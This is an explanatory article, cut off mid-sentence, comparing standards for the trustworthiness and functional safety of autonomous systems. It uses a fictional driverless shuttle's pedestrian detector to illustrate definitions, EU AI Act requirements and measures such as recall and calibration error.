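# Measuring the trustworthiness of autonomous systems, and how this relates to functional safety

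## What trustworthiness and functional safety mean

In engineering, a system's trustworthiness is its ability to meet its stakeholders' expectations in a way that someone can check. Functional safety, an older and narrower idea, is the part of safety that depends on protective functions, such as an emergency brake, working correctly when needed. Both ideas now apply to autonomous systems such as driverless vehicles, delivery robots and drones. Anyone who wants to deploy such a system among the public needs evidence of both its trustworthiness and its functional safety.

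ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence* (2024), a technical report on functional safety and AI (TR 5469), describes how functional safety began with hardware. When protective functions consisted of hardware alone, engineers worked mainly to make random hardware failures rarer and less harmful. As software took over more of these functions, attention moved to mistakes in design and development. Machine learning changes the work again, because an image recogniser's behaviour comes from examples that developers collect, and nobody specifies what it should do with every possible image.

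### A shuttle that must brake for pedestrians

A small driverless shuttle carries passengers between a railway station and a hospital, along two kilometres of road shared with pedestrians. The shuttle is fictional and its figures are illustrative. It has eight seats and a top speed of 15 km/h. A camera films the road ahead, and a detector (a neural network) marks the pedestrians in each image. A controller applies the brakes if it calculates that any of them is in the shuttle's path or about to step into it. An operator in a control room watches several shuttles and can stop any of them remotely.

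At 15 km/h the shuttle covers about 4.2 metres every second. If the brakes take effect half a second after a pedestrian comes into view, and then slow the shuttle by 3 metres per second every second, it travels about 2.1 metres before braking starts and another 2.9 metres before it stops, 5 metres in all. A detector that first recognises someone at 4 metres does so too late for the shuttle to stop in time, even if its confidence score is high.

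*Assessing Trustworthiness of Autonomous Systems* (Chance, Abeywickrama and colleagues, 2023) defines an autonomous system as a system of software, machines and people that can act with little or no human supervision. The shuttle fits this definition, and the operator in the control room is part of the system. The detector is a learned component, meaning that its behaviour comes from training on data, whereas programmers wrote the controller's rules.

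A system's operational design domain is the set of conditions in which its designers intend it to work. For the shuttle, these are the mapped route, daylight or street lighting, dry weather or light rain, speeds up to 15 km/h, and the usual traffic of pedestrians and cyclists. Snow is outside the domain, so the shuttle should stay in its depot on snowy mornings. A test result mainly supports conclusions about the part of the domain in which the test was run. If the detector misses one pedestrian in ten thousand on summer afternoons, an assessor can infer very little from that figure about its performance on a wet November evening, which is also within the domain.

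### Trustworthiness, and trust

ISO/IEC's vocabulary *Trustworthiness* (TS 5723, 2022) defines trustworthiness as the "ability to meet stakeholders' expectations in a verifiable way". According to a note to the definition, verifiability includes measurability and demonstrability by objective evidence. This is stricter than everyday usage. A shuttle that never misses a pedestrian is not trustworthy by this definition if its manufacturer cannot show this. But the note does not require every expectation to be expressed as a number. How often the shuttle's detector misses people has to be measured, whereas an inspector can check whether the operator's stop button works by pressing it.

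According to ISO/IEC JTC 1's *Trustworthiness* (2026), an advisory group spent most of 2019 collecting what different committees had written on the subject and distilling the common elements into this one sentence. The wording is general because it had to cover organisations, data and services as well as machines.

It also sets no required level of trustworthiness. How much a system must achieve depends on what its stakeholders expect, so a system can qualify by achieving little if they expect little. ISO/IEC's *Information technology* (2020), an earlier overview of trustworthiness in AI, expressly excludes levels of trustworthiness from its scope. Chance and colleagues want assessors to judge a system against a set of appropriate standards, which leaves the required level to whoever writes those standards. They find that suitable standards are missing or immature for some expectations, such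 as fairness, and propose that expert groups of stakeholders decide what matters in each application. Their stakeholders include users, operators, regulators, manufacturers and "unintended users". For the shuttle, this last group is the important one because it includes pedestrians in the road, who are not passengers.

Trust is an attitude that a person has towards a system, and Chance and colleagues distinguish it from the trustworthiness of the system itself. People can trust a system too little or too much. A passenger may refuse to board a shuttle with an excellent record, and a teenager may step in front of one with a poor record, assuming it will stop. Chance and colleagues warn that such miscalibration can have serious consequences. The distinction also matters for measurement, because a passenger survey measures trust, and favourable answers are not evidence that the shuttle's detector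 can detect people in the dark.

Verification and validation means checking a system against expectations. Chance and colleagues treat them as one process that builds confidence that a system is correct relative to its requirements, but engineers commonly separate them. Verification is checking whether the system meets its written requirements, and validation is checking whether a system that meets them does what people need where they will use it. If the shuttle's requirements mention only adults who walk upright, it could pass every verification test and still fail validation on its first day at the hospital, where many of the people in the road use wheelchairs. Verification therefore depends on a good specification, and Chance and colleagues consider writing one for an autonomous system to be among the harder tasks.

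### From harm to safety function

Functional safety has its own set of definitions, each of which builds on the one before. They come from IEC 61508, the field's basic international standard, and ISO/IEC TR 5469 reproduces them.

Harm is physical injury, damage to people's health, or damage to property or the environment. A hazard is a potential source of harm: here, a heavy vehicle in motion on a road with people in it. A hazardous event is an event that may result in harm, such as the shuttle failing to stop for a pedestrian in its path. Risk combines the probability that harm occurs with the severity of that harm. The low top speed of the shuttle mainly reduces severity, and the detector reduces probability. (Management standards use "risk" more loosely, for any effect of uncertainty on objectives, so that a late shuttle is a risk as well. Functional safety does not use the word in that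 way.)

IEC 61508 defines safety as freedom from risk that is not tolerable. Tolerable risk is the level of risk that people accept "in a given context based on the current state of the art". A safe shuttle may therefore still hurt someone, if it does so rarely enough. The tolerable level also changes with the state of the art, so a collision rate that is tolerable for the first driverless shuttles may no longer be tolerable once better detectors are on sale.

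TS 5723 defines safety differently, as the property of a system that does not, under defined conditions, lead to a state that endangers life, health, property or the environment. This definition does not mention tolerance, and read literally it is very demanding, since any vehicle that moves among pedestrians puts them in some danger. The IEC 61508 definition is more useful for measurement because an engineer can estimate a risk and compare it with a limit. Its weakness is that somebody has to choose the limit, and engineering alone cannot justify the choice.

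A safety function achieves or maintains a safe state with respect to a specific hazardous event. The shuttle's main safety function is to recognise a pedestrian in its path and stop before reaching them. Standing still is usually the safe state, but not on a level crossing.

Functional safety is the part of overall safety that depends on the correct functioning of the electrical, electronic and programmable safety-related systems and of other risk reduction measures. A shorter definition in IEC's online dictionary, Electropedia's *functional safety* (2013), refers to units "operating correctly in response to their inputs". For the shuttle, the safety-related system is the whole path from camera through detector and controller to brakes, and any operator action that safety depends on.

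### Why functional safety is narrower than safety

The introductory guide to the standard by IEC (2004) explains the difference with the example of an electric motor that may overheat. A sensor in the windings that cuts the current in time is an instance of functional safety because it has to respond to the temperature. Insulation that withstands the heat may protect against the same hazard, but it is not functional safety because it works passively.

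The shuttle's braking for pedestrians is part of functional safety. Its soft, rounded front, which makes an impact less harmful, and its route, which avoids the hospital's busiest entrance, are part of safety but not of functional safety. IEC 61508 ranks such measures by priority: first inherently safe design, then guards and protective devices, then information for users. ISO/IEC places functional safety at the second step. The guide also calls functional safety "just one method of dealing with hazards" and gives inherently safe design primary importance. A manufacturer with a mediocre detector might therefore do better to lower the shuttle's speed than to collect more training images.

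Some hazards fall outside functional safety. IEC's *Functional safety of electrical/electronic/programmable electronic safety-related systems* (2025), a draft of the third edition of the standard's first part, excludes hazards that arise from the electronic equipment itself. If the detector's computer gives a mechanic an electric shock, for example, that is a safety problem that other standards cover.

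The boundary is less sharp than the motor example suggests. TR 5469 points out that "other risk reduction measures" include non-technical functions, so an attendant whose job is to hold back pedestrians at a crossing could count. The phrase "correct functioning" is harder to apply. Suppose the detector runs exactly as its developers trained it, on faultless hardware, and overlooks a man in a dark coat against a dark wall. Whether it functioned correctly depends on what it was supposed to do, and a complete statement of that may not exist for a learned component.

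### Two starting points

The larger difference between the two approaches is where they begin. Functional safety begins with a hazard. IEC's guide gives the example of a machine with a rotating blade under a hinged cover, which an operator lifts for cleaning. The hazard analysis might show that the blade must stop within one second whenever the cover rises by 5 millimetres or more. Stopping the blade in this way is the safety function. A risk assessment then estimates how bad an injury could be, from a bruise to an amputation, and how often somebody lifts the cover. These estimates determine how dependable the function must be, which the standard expresses as one of four safety integrity levels.

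The same steps work for the shuttle. The hazardous event is a collision with a pedestrian in the path. The safety function might be to stop the shuttle before it reaches a pedestrian who is in the path and at least 5 metres ahead. The risk assessment sets a limit on how often this function may fail, based on how badly an impact at 15 km/h would injure a hospital patient and how often people step into the road. Engineers then work out the detector range, maximum controller delay and braking force needed to meet that limit, so they can trace each requirement back to the injury it helps prevent.

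Assessing trustworthiness starts with listing what people expect of a system, then gathering evidence on whether it meets each expectation. ISO/IEC TS 5723 gives fifteen examples of these expectations, which it calls characteristics. They range from accountability to usability and include safety, and different ones apply in different contexts. For the shuttle, the hospital may expect it to arrive on time, passengers may expect that nobody passes on the camera footage, and an accident investigator may expect to be able to find out why it did not brake. A hazard analysis would be unlikely to cover the footage, because leaking it causes no physical injury.

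A hazard analysis yields a target, so the work is done once the risk is tolerable. However, it leaves out anything that matters to people but does not physically harm anyone, as well as any hazard that the analysts failed to think of. A list of expectations covers more, but it does not show how much is enough for any item, or when the list is complete.

The two disciplines also overlap more than their starting points suggest. Security is on the list of expectations, and an attacker who blinds the detector can cause the same collision as a broken camera. The 2004 guide left protection against unauthorised persons outside IEC 61508. The IEC draft of 2025 requires analysts to consider malicious acts among the hazards, although it leaves the detailed security requirements to other standards. If the detector misses wheelchair users more often than people on foot, it fails an expectation of fairness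 and also raises the risk of a collision, so measuring how often it misses each group serves both disciplines.

No such measurement is enough to make the detector safe. According to IEC's guide, determining either safety or functional safety requires considering the whole system and its environment. For example, a miss rate that is tolerable in a shuttle travelling at 15 km/h could be intolerable in a bus travelling at 50 km/h.

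### Who writes the rules

Most of the documents come from two international organisations: ISO, the International Organization for Standardization, and IEC, the International Electrotechnical Commission. National bodies are their members, and experts from those bodies do the drafting in committees. The following committees matter most here:

- ISO/IEC JTC 1 is the joint committee of the two organisations for information technology. Its subcommittee SC 42 deals with artificial intelligence and wrote TR 5469. A separate working group, WG 13, looks after the general vocabulary of trustworthiness in TS 5723.
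- IEC SC 65A belongs to the committee for industrial measurement, control and automation, and writes IEC 61508.
- ISO TC 22/SC 32 deals with the electronics of road vehicles. It writes ISO 26262, which adapts IEC 61508 to them.
- CEN-CENELEC JTC 21 is the European committee for AI standards, including those that are to support the EU's AI Act.
- DKE is the German commission for electrical and information technologies, and takes part in the IEC's work on Germany's behalf. Germany also has application rules of its own, such as VDE-AR-E 2842-61 on autonomous systems.

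The vocabulary of trustworthiness comes from information technology, and the vocabulary of functional safety comes from industrial control, which helps explain why the two define safety differently.

The documents also differ in force. ISO distinguishes several kinds, of which four matter here.

| Kind of document | Purpose | Example |
|---|---|---|
| International standard | Sets out agreed rules, guidelines or characteristics | IEC 61508 |
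| Technical specification (TS) | Covers work still in development, or without enough agreement for a standard; may become one later | ISO/IEC TS 5723 |
| Technical report (TR) | Informs, for instance about the state of the art; sets no requirements | ISO/IEC TR 5469 |
| Publicly available specification (PAS) | Answers an urgent need quickly; lapses or becomes a standard after six years at most | ISO/PAS 8800, on AI in road vehicles |

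An international standard needs the widest agreement. A draft passes only if at least 75% of the national members that vote approve it, according to ISO (2025). An approved standard is still not law. IEC describes its publications as recommendations, and manufacturers must follow them only where a contract, a regulator or a statute requires it.

This leaves a gap for the shuttle's detector. TR 5469 deals most directly with learned components in safety functions, but as a technical report it contains no requirements that a manufacturer could comply with. SC 42 is drafting a technical specification to follow it, TS 22440, ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence*, whose first part is titled "Requirements". IEC 61508 is also changing. Voting on the third edition of its first part, IEC's *Functional safety of electrical/electronic/programmable electronic safety-related systems* (2026), closed on 13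 November 2026. Until that edition appears, the 2010 edition remains the published text.

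## The properties into which trustworthiness is divided

Standards committees, public authorities and researchers have each divided trustworthiness into properties, and their lists differ in length, wording and what they leave out. The choice matters because assessors tend to look for evidence only about the properties on their list. If the shuttle's assessors use a list without fairness, they may never check whether the detector misses wheelchair users more often than people on foot.

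### Six lists

The oldest of the six lists compared here comes from research on computer failures. Avizienis, Laprie, Randell and Landwehr set it out in *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing* (2004).

ISO/IEC's *Overview of trustworthiness in artificial intelligence* (2020), also known as TR 24028, lists twelve characteristics of trustworthiness. ISO/IEC 22989 (2022), the international standard on AI terminology, repeats the list. ISO/IEC TS 5723 has the same twelve plus accuracy, controllability and robustness.

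The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published its AI Risk Management Framework, a voluntary guide for organisations, in 2023. The High-Level Expert Group on AI, appointed by the European Commission, set out seven requirements in its *Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI* (2019). Chance and colleagues drew up eight categories specifically for autonomous systems. Other lists include the quality model in ISO/IEC 25059 and the aspects in the German rule VDE-AR-E 2842-61.

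| List | Origin | Properties |
|---|---|---|
| Avizienis and colleagues (2004) | Analysis of computer failures | Availability, reliability, safety, integrity, maintainability; confidentiality is added for security |
| ISO/IEC TR 24028 (2020) and ISO/IEC 22989 (2022) | Committee agreement | Reliability, availability, resilience, security, privacy, safety, accountability, transparency, integrity, authenticity, quality, usability |
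| ISO/IEC TS 5723 (2022) | Committee selection from existing vocabularies | The same twelve, plus accuracy, controllability, robustness |
| NIST framework (2023) | Public consultation | Valid and reliable; safe; secure and resilient; accountable and transparent; explainable and interpretable; privacy-enhanced; fair, with harmful bias managed |
| EU expert group (2019) | Ethical principles | Human agency and oversight; technical robustness and safety; privacy and data governance; transparency; diversity, non-discrimination and fairness; societal and environmental well-being; accountability |
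| Chance and colleagues (2023) | Literature review | Functionality, reliability, robustness, security, compatibility, usability, regulatability, ethical |

No property has its own entry in all six lists. Fairness appears in the NIST and EU lists, and Chance and colleagues include it under "ethical", but Avizienis and colleagues and both ISO/IEC lists omit it. Some differences are only in grouping. For example, Avizienis and colleagues treat maintainability as a separate attribute, while Chance and colleagues make it part of robustness.

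### How each list came about

TS 5723 takes most of its definitions from existing ISO and IEC vocabularies. It uses the wording that best suited trustworthiness, and gives a term two definitions where different fields needed different ones. Reusing definitions made agreement easier, but some come from standards on quite different subjects. One definition of transparency comes from ISO 16759, on the carbon footprint of printed media, and one of resilience comes from ISO 15392, on sustainability in buildings.

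The fifteen characteristics in TS 5723 are only examples, so a manufacturer cannot establish trustworthiness by showing that a system has all of them, and the committee did not have to justify leaving out fairness. TR 24028 similarly omits explainability and controllability from its twelve characteristics, although it discusses both as ways to establish trust.

NIST's list is more structured, with validity and reliability as a base for the other characteristics, and accountability and transparency relating to all of them. NIST's own lists also vary with the purpose of the document. An earlier NIST report on explainable AI, which Chance and colleagues summarise, includes interoperability and leaves out resilience.

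The EU expert group derived its seven requirements from four ethical principles: respect for human autonomy, prevention of harm, fairness and explicability. This approach covers people whom an engineering committee might overlook, including those who never use the system, but some of the resulting requirements, such as societal and environmental well-being, are hard to measure on a single shuttle. Chance and colleagues criticise a similar set of ethical principles, by Thiebes and colleagues, for omitting functionality and dependability. They also object that the list by Avizienis and colleagues may be too specific to computing and neglect ethics and verifiability.

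Chance and colleagues reviewed more than 60 papers and standards on autonomous systems, human-robot interaction and cyber-physical systems (physical machinery under software control). They collected the properties these texts expect of a trustworthy system, grouped related words, counted how often the words occurred, and sorted them into eight categories. For example, they put "reliable", "stable", "predictable" and "reputable" under reliability. The categories range from the most objective, functionality, to the most subjective, ethical.

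A review like this shows what authors write about, which may not be what matters most for a particular machine. Sorting terms into categories also takes judgement. For example, "reputable" fits better under trust, which Chance and colleagues distinguish from trustworthiness, because a good reputation is an opinion people hold about a system. Their categories also overlap, although they say a useful set would be independent. Their description of security includes reliability, so an assessor who scored all eight categories could count reliability twice.

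### One word, several meanings

Two lists can contain the same word but require different evidence for it. Even within TS 5723, reliability, resilience, transparency, integrity and quality each have two definitions.

TS 5723 defines reliability for cybersecurity as the "property of consistent intended behaviour and results", and for systems as the ability to perform as required, without failure, for a given time interval and under given conditions. An assessor using the system definition has to record the interval, which may be in hours or kilometres, and conditions such as the weather. For example, the assessor could report that the shuttle drove 10,000 km in dry daylight without once failing to brake for a pedestrian. The cybersecurity definition mentions neither an interval nor conditions, so one assessor could test for a day and another for a year, and both could report on "reliability".

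Which of two systems is more resilient can depend on the definition used. Suppose mud covers part of the camera lens on each of two shuttles. The first slows to walking pace and keeps running until a mechanic cleans the lens that evening. The second stops, washes its own lens and is back at full speed after twenty seconds. The first is more resilient under the system definition in TS 5723, because it maintains its function and degrades gracefully. ISO/IEC 22989 defines resilience as the ability to recover quickly after an incident, which makes the second shuttle more resilient.

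TS 5723 uses the ISO/IEC 22989 definition of robustness, but requires a system to maintain its level of performance under "a variety of circumstances" rather than "any circumstances". No shuttle that relies on a camera could meet the original requirement, because its performance would drop if something covered the lens. The new wording is achievable but vague, because noon and dusk alone would count as a variety of circumstances. Testers therefore have to specify the circumstances, and the obvious source for these is the shuttle's operational design domain.

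Both definitions concern only whether performance stays constant. A detector that misses one pedestrian in ten in every kind of weather is therefore robust under both, though far too dangerous to use. Chance and colleagues use a broader robustness category, which includes how easily people can maintain, modify and extend a system. A shuttle that cannot drive in snow, but that its developers could quickly retrain to do so, would score well on that part of the category, but the ease of retraining would not count under the ISO/IEC definitions.

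ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 42, the subcommittee for AI, has tried to clarify its vocabulary. The *Trustworthiness characteristics matrix*, compiled by members of one of its working groups, compares the terms in 20 published and planned documents and flags early definitions that no longer apply. The table below draws on the matrix and on TS 5723. TR 29119-11, which appears twice, is a guide to testing AI-based systems.

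| Word | One definition | Another definition | A case where they disagree |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accountability | Actions can be traced to whoever performed them (TR 24028) | Someone is answerable for them (ISO/IEC 22989) | A log shows which command released the brakes, but manufacturer and operator both deny responsibility |
| Security | People and products have only the access to data that they are authorised to have (TR 24028) | The system resists intentional, unauthorised acts designed to harm it (TS 5723) | A vandal dazzles the camera with a laser and never touches any data |
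| Transparency | Access to the algorithm and its data (TR 29119-11) | Appropriate information for stakeholders (ISO/IEC 22989) | The manufacturer publishes the detector's limits but keeps the training images secret |
| Autonomy | Working for sustained periods without human intervention (TR 29119-11) | Being able to change one's own goal or domain of use without outside control (ISO/IEC 22989) | The shuttle drives itself all day, always on the same route |

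In the ethical principles of Thiebes and colleagues, autonomy means almost the reverse: preserving people's ability to make decisions.

The matrix also contains two definitions of safety, and marks both as out of date without giving a replacement. The first is the familiar definition of safety as freedom from risk that is not tolerable. The second defines it as the "expectation" that a system does not endanger anyone under defined conditions. TS 5723 has nearly the same definition but calls safety a "property" instead of an "expectation". The change matters for measurement because people can expect a shuttle to be safe even when its brakes are poor.

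### When safety and security share a name

The Chinese word *anquan* covers both safety and security. Zhao (2026), in *此安全非彼安全* ("Not All anquan Is the Same"), proposes that technical writers keep *anquan* for safety and use *anbao*, a word associated with guarding and protection, for security. Zhao takes the distinction from the safety researchers Bloomfield and Rushby, for whom safety concerns the harm a system may do to its environment and security concerns the harm the environment may do to the system.

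Zhao illustrates the practical consequences with an automated vehicle whose developers argue that they have a countermeasure for every hazard they identified. An attacker then bypasses the check on software updates and installs an update that changes the vehicle's perception threshold. This breaches security and also defeats the safety argument. If the review documents call both kinds of problem *anquan*, reviewers may ask only whether the hazard analysis was complete, and may not think to ask for an analysis of possible attackers or evidence that the update check works.

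Zhao argues from examples like this one and has no data on how often reviewers make the mistake. Chinese laws and standards prescribe many existing names, so Zhao suggests that writers keep the official titles and add the new term beside them. Zhao answers the objection that safety and security are intertwined anyway by saying that engineers need separate names before they can study how one affects the other. Separate names are not enough, however, since English has both words and TR 24028 and TS 5723 still differ on whether the vandal with the laser is a security problem.

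### One property among equals, or the aim of the others

TS 5723 lists safety alphabetically, between robustness and security, and gives it the same status as usability. Functional safety engineers instead value the other properties for their effect on safety. They care about a detector's robustness, for example, because a detector that fails in the rain can get someone injured.

ISO/PAS 8800, the specification on AI in road vehicles, treats safety-related properties as a subset of the general properties of AI systems. For the shuttle's detector, this subset would include robustness to rain but might not include how easily a mechanic can read the detector's status display.

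Chance and colleagues have no category for safety, and instead put the avoidance of harm under "ethical" and the avoidance of failures under "functionality". But they say that any safety-critical system must emphasise safety, "possibly to the detriment of other qualities". In their proposed assessment, stakeholders would rate how critical each property is, so the emphasis on safety would come from the ratings.

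The main argument for treating safety as the aim is that it gives other properties a target. Engineers can work out how robust a detector must be for the shuttle to injure people rarely enough, but nobody can say how robust a detector should be in general. Safety is also a property of the whole shuttle on its route, whereas engineers can measure some kinds of robustness on the detector alone. A list that puts safety and robustness side by side therefore mixes a property of the system with a property of one of its parts.

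The main argument against using safety to set the required level of every property is that some properties, such as passengers' privacy, matter even when no one is injured. The two arguments apply to different properties, since safety can set the required level for those that affect braking but not for privacy. European standards writers are taking another approach, which is to widen the meaning of harm.

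### The list in EU law

The European Union's AI Act of 2024 turns a list of properties into legal requirements for high-risk AI systems, which are systems that could significantly harm people's health, safety or fundamental rights. *Harmonised Standards for the European AI Act*, a brief by the European Commission's Joint Research Centre (JRC), lists requirements on risk management, data, logging, technical documentation, transparency, human oversight, accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. These requirements are meant to protect health, safety and fundamental rights, and safety is not listed as a separate requirement.

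The requirements do not apply directly to vehicles that need EU type approval, but the Commission must take them into account when it adopts detailed rules under vehicle law. The shuttle therefore only illustrates what the requirements mean.

Article 15 requires "an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness, and cybersecurity" throughout the system's lifecycle. In the instructions for use, the provider (whoever develops the system and sells it under their own name) must declare its accuracy and the metrics used to measure it. Robustness means resilience to errors, faults and inconsistencies in the system or its environment, and one way to achieve it is through backup or fail-safe plans. Cybersecurity means resistance to outsiders who try to alter the system's use, outputs or performance. The article lists attacks specific to AI, such as data poisoning (tampering with the training data) and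 adversarial examples (inputs designed to cause a mistake).

The same accident can fall under accuracy, robustness or cybersecurity, depending on its cause. If the shuttle fails to detect a man in a dark coat on a clear evening, its accuracy is in question. If a faulty camera caused the failure, the question is about robustness, and if someone tampered with the shuttle's training images, it is about cybersecurity.

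Article 15 contains no numerical values, and the standards that support it may not supply many. According to the JRC brief, standards may be unable to prescribe accuracy metrics and thresholds for every high-risk system, and should instead require providers to demonstrate that the ones they choose are appropriate. Two shuttle manufacturers could therefore declare different miss rates and both comply, if each could justify its choice.

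Three other articles cover what people can find out about a system and how they can intervene. Article 12 requires automatic logging of events. Article 13 requires information that lets the organisation using the system understand its capabilities, limits and outputs. Article 14 requires effective human oversight, which for the shuttle would include the operator's ability to stop it remotely.

CEN-CENELEC's draft standard on logging, *AI trustworthiness framework*, shows how a standard can make such a requirement checkable. Its definition of traceability requires logs that let an authority or the provider verify that the system was operating in line with the version on the market and stayed within its intended purpose. The shuttle's logs would need to record which version of the detector was running and whether the shuttle was on its mapped route. How much traceability is needed depends on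 the possible harm. If the harm is irreversible, for example, the provider has to keep the logs for as long as it may take to identify the harm and find its cause.

According to the draft, an expected change that does not occur also counts as an event. If the controller commands braking and the brakes do not engage, the shuttle can log the failure. A failure to detect a pedestrian is harder to log, because the shuttle has no record that anyone was there unless another sensor detected the pedestrian or the operator saw them.

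The draft defines harm as injury or damage to health, "or interference with fundamental rights". Damage to property counts only if it can lead to one of these. Under IEC 61508, damage to property is harm in itself, but a violation of rights is not. If the shuttle dents an empty parked car, that is harm under IEC 61508 but normally not under the draft. If it leaks footage of a patient entering a clinic, that is harm only under the draft.

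### The standards that are to fill in the law

The AI Act relies on harmonised standards, which European standards bodies write at the Commission's request. Once the EU's Official Journal publishes a standard's reference, a system that conforms to the standard is presumed to meet the corresponding legal requirements. According to the European Commission, authorities then bear the burden of proving that the system does not comply.

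The Commission prefers international standards where they fit the Act, but many do not. The JRC brief points out that existing ISO/IEC work tends to protect the objectives of the organisation that uses AI, whereas the Act protects individuals. Documents that contain only guidance also cannot support a presumption of conformity.

The Commission asked for standards in ten areas. One planned series, EN 18229, covers five of them: logging, transparency, human oversight, accuracy and robustness. Cybersecurity and risk management have separate draft European standards, prEN 18282 and prEN 18228.

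The committee has changed how it divides the series. In November 2025, Portail Qualité, a Luxembourg government website, listed two parts, one on logging, transparency and human oversight and the other on accuracy and robustness. By July 2026, Portail Qualité's *AI Act and Standardization* (2026) listed three parts, on logging, transparency and human oversight, and none on accuracy or robustness. Accuracy and robustness then became Parts 4 and 5. *AI trustworthiness framework*, a project page of the German standards institute DIN, dates the start of work on accuracy to 4 August 2026, and DIN gives the same date for robustness.

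| Part of EN 18229 | Subject | Latest step, as of early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Logging | Submitted to enquiry on 28 May 2026 |
| 2 | Transparency | German edition of the draft dated January 2027; DIN still lists it under the old title, "Accuracy and robustness" |
| 3 | Human oversight | German edition of the draft published on 7 August 2026; comments closed on 7 October (DIN) |
| 4 | Accuracy | Project began on 4 August 2026 |
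| 5 | Robustness | Project began on 4 August 2026 |

During an enquiry, national members vote and comment on a draft. A formal vote on a revised text normally follows. To speed up the AI standards, CEN and CENELEC decided to skip the formal vote if the enquiry is positive, as their *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) explains. Comments from the enquiry then have to wait for the next version, so a flaw that reviewers find in the logging draft could remain in the first published edition.

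The standards were originally due in April 2025, and the committee also missed an extended deadline in August 2025. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a research briefing last updated in October 2026, cites the missing standards as one reason why legislators postponed the rules for high-risk systems. Under the amended Act, these rules apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses listed in Annex III, such as recruitment and education, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products covered by the EU product laws listed in Annex I.

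By October 2026, only one of the harmonised standards had appeared, EN 18286 on quality management. It covers how a provider runs its organisation, so it does not define accuracy or robustness. Work on the parts meant to define them began less than sixteen months before the December 2027 date.

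## How a property becomes a measurement

To show that the shuttle's detector is accurate and robust, its manufacturer has to express both properties as quantities. The European standards meant to explain how are still being written. One existing method comes from SQuaRE (Systems and software Quality Requirements and Evaluation), a family of software quality standards that ISO/IEC 25059 extended to AI (ISO/IEC, 2023).

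### From characteristic to threshold

SQuaRE divides the quality of a product into characteristics, such as reliability, and divides each of these into sub-characteristics, such as robustness. To evaluate a sub-characteristic, testers choose a measure, which is a quantity whose value comes from measurement. A measure can be a single count or reading, or the result of a measurement function, which combines several counts or readings into one figure. The testers then compare its value with an acceptance threshold. The table shows these steps for three sub-characteristics of the shuttle, with illustrative thresholds.

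| Step | Finding pedestrians | Coping with rain | Stopping remotely |
|---|---|---|---|
| Characteristic | Functional suitability | Reliability | Security |
| Sub-characteristic | Functional correctness | Robustness | Intervenability |
| What testers record | Pedestrians present, pedestrians detected | Share detected in dry scenes and in rain | Time of the operator's command, time the brakes engage |
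| Measurement function | Detected divided by present | Dry share minus rain share | Second time minus first |
| Acceptance threshold | At least 99% | At most 2 percentage points | At most 1 second in every trial |

The standard supplies only the first two rows. Later guidance on evaluation, TS 25058 (ISO/IEC, 2024), gives no exact measurements or thresholds because these vary with the system. For many sub-characteristics it refers to the measures in ISO/IEC 25023, an older standard for software in general. For functional correctness it also recommends methods, including simulation, field trials, comparison with a similar system and tests against identified risk scenarios. ISO/IEC is preparing a second edition that is to contain a set of quality measures. These could give manufacturers common formulas, but the threshold for a safety function would still have to be derived from the hazard.

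### What changes for AI

The 2023 edition of ISO/IEC 25059 added five sub-characteristics for AI: functional adaptability, user controllability, transparency, robustness and intervenability. Intervenability is the degree to which an operator can intervene in time to prevent harm. The standard places it under security, so an evaluator will not find the shuttle's remote stop under safety.

The draft second edition, CEN's *prEN ISO/IEC 25059* (2025), adds environmental sustainability and a separate quality model for AI services. It also follows a newer general model of software quality, in which safety is one of nine product characteristics, with sub-characteristics such as "fail safe" and "hazard warning". The 2023 edition had no safety characteristic and covered health and safety risks only under quality in use. Voting on the draft closed on 12 March 2026, and CEN expects to publish the standard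 in July 2027.

Functional correctness also needed a new interpretation. SQuaRE defines it as the degree to which a product "provides the correct results with the needed degree of precision". The draft first edition (ISO/IEC, 2022) kept this definition but added a note that AI systems do not usually provide functional correctness in all observed circumstances. Evaluators therefore have to measure both correctness and incorrectness carefully.

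An autonomous shuttle may use a programmed controller to calculate braking distances and a trained detector to spot people. If the controller miscalculates a distance, a programmer can find the faulty rule and correct it, so it is reasonable to require the right answer every time. If the detector misses a man in a dark coat, no faulty line of code explains the miss. Retraining may help it detect him but make it worse at detecting other people. Requiring a detector never to miss anyone would probably rule out every detector, so evaluators have to measure how often it misses people and in which conditions.

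### Recall and calibration

The usual measure of how many pedestrians a detector finds is recall:

recall = TP / (TP + FN)

TP (true positives) is the number of pedestrians the detector marks, and FN (false negatives) is the number it misses. Testers first have to define what counts as marking a pedestrian. They might require the detector's box to overlap enough with one that a person drew around the same pedestrian.

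Suppose testers show the detector 1,000 scenes with one pedestrian in each, and it misses 30. Its recall is 970 / 1,000, or 97%. But 100 of the scenes are at night, and it misses the pedestrian in 25 of them. Its recall is therefore 75 / 100, or 75%, at night and 895 / 900, or 99.4%, by day.

The detector's 97% recall holds only for a mixture of nine day scenes to one night scene. If half the pedestrians the shuttle meets in December are out after dark, recall falls to about 87%. DIS 24029-3, a draft standard on statistical methods (ISO/IEC, 2025), treats this kind of change as a robustness concern. Its example is a speech recogniser designed for equal numbers of men and women but used where 80% of the speakers are men.

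TS 25058 recommends testing on known groups within the data to reveal such differences. This works only if somebody has recorded the relevant attribute. If the scenes aren't labelled for lighting, the testers see 30 misses but can't connect them to lighting. The night figure is also less certain than the overall one because it comes from only 100 scenes. If these scenes are independent, its 95% confidence interval is roughly 66% to 82%.

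The detector also gives each detection a confidence score between 0 and 1. The scores are well calibrated if, for example, about 80% of the detections with a score of 0.8 really are pedestrians. ISO/IEC TS 25058 recommends calibrating such scores and using them to decide whether to act on an output or switch to a backup, but gives no formula. A common choice is expected calibration error (ECE). Testers sort the detections into groups, or bins, with similar scores, and calculate:

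ECE = Σ (n_b / N) × |accuracy_b − confidence_b|

Here n_b is the number of detections in bin b, N is the total across all bins, accuracy_b is the share of detections in the bin that are correct, and confidence_b is the average score of all detections in the bin. Suppose 800 detections have an average score of 0.95 and 760 of them (95%) are correct. Another 200 have an average score of 0.80, but only 120 (60%) are correct. The first bin adds nothing to the error. The second holds 0.2 of the detections and has a gap of 0.2 between confidence and accuracy, so the ECE is 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04. That looks small, although the detector is overconfident by 20 percentage points on a fifth of its detections.

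This calculation also leaves out every pedestrian the detector missed, because without a detection there is no score. A detector with a calibration error of zero could still miss a quarter of the people on the road at night.

### Proofs, samples and field trials

Robustness concerns what happens to the output when the input changes. For one test image x, a detector f is locally robust if

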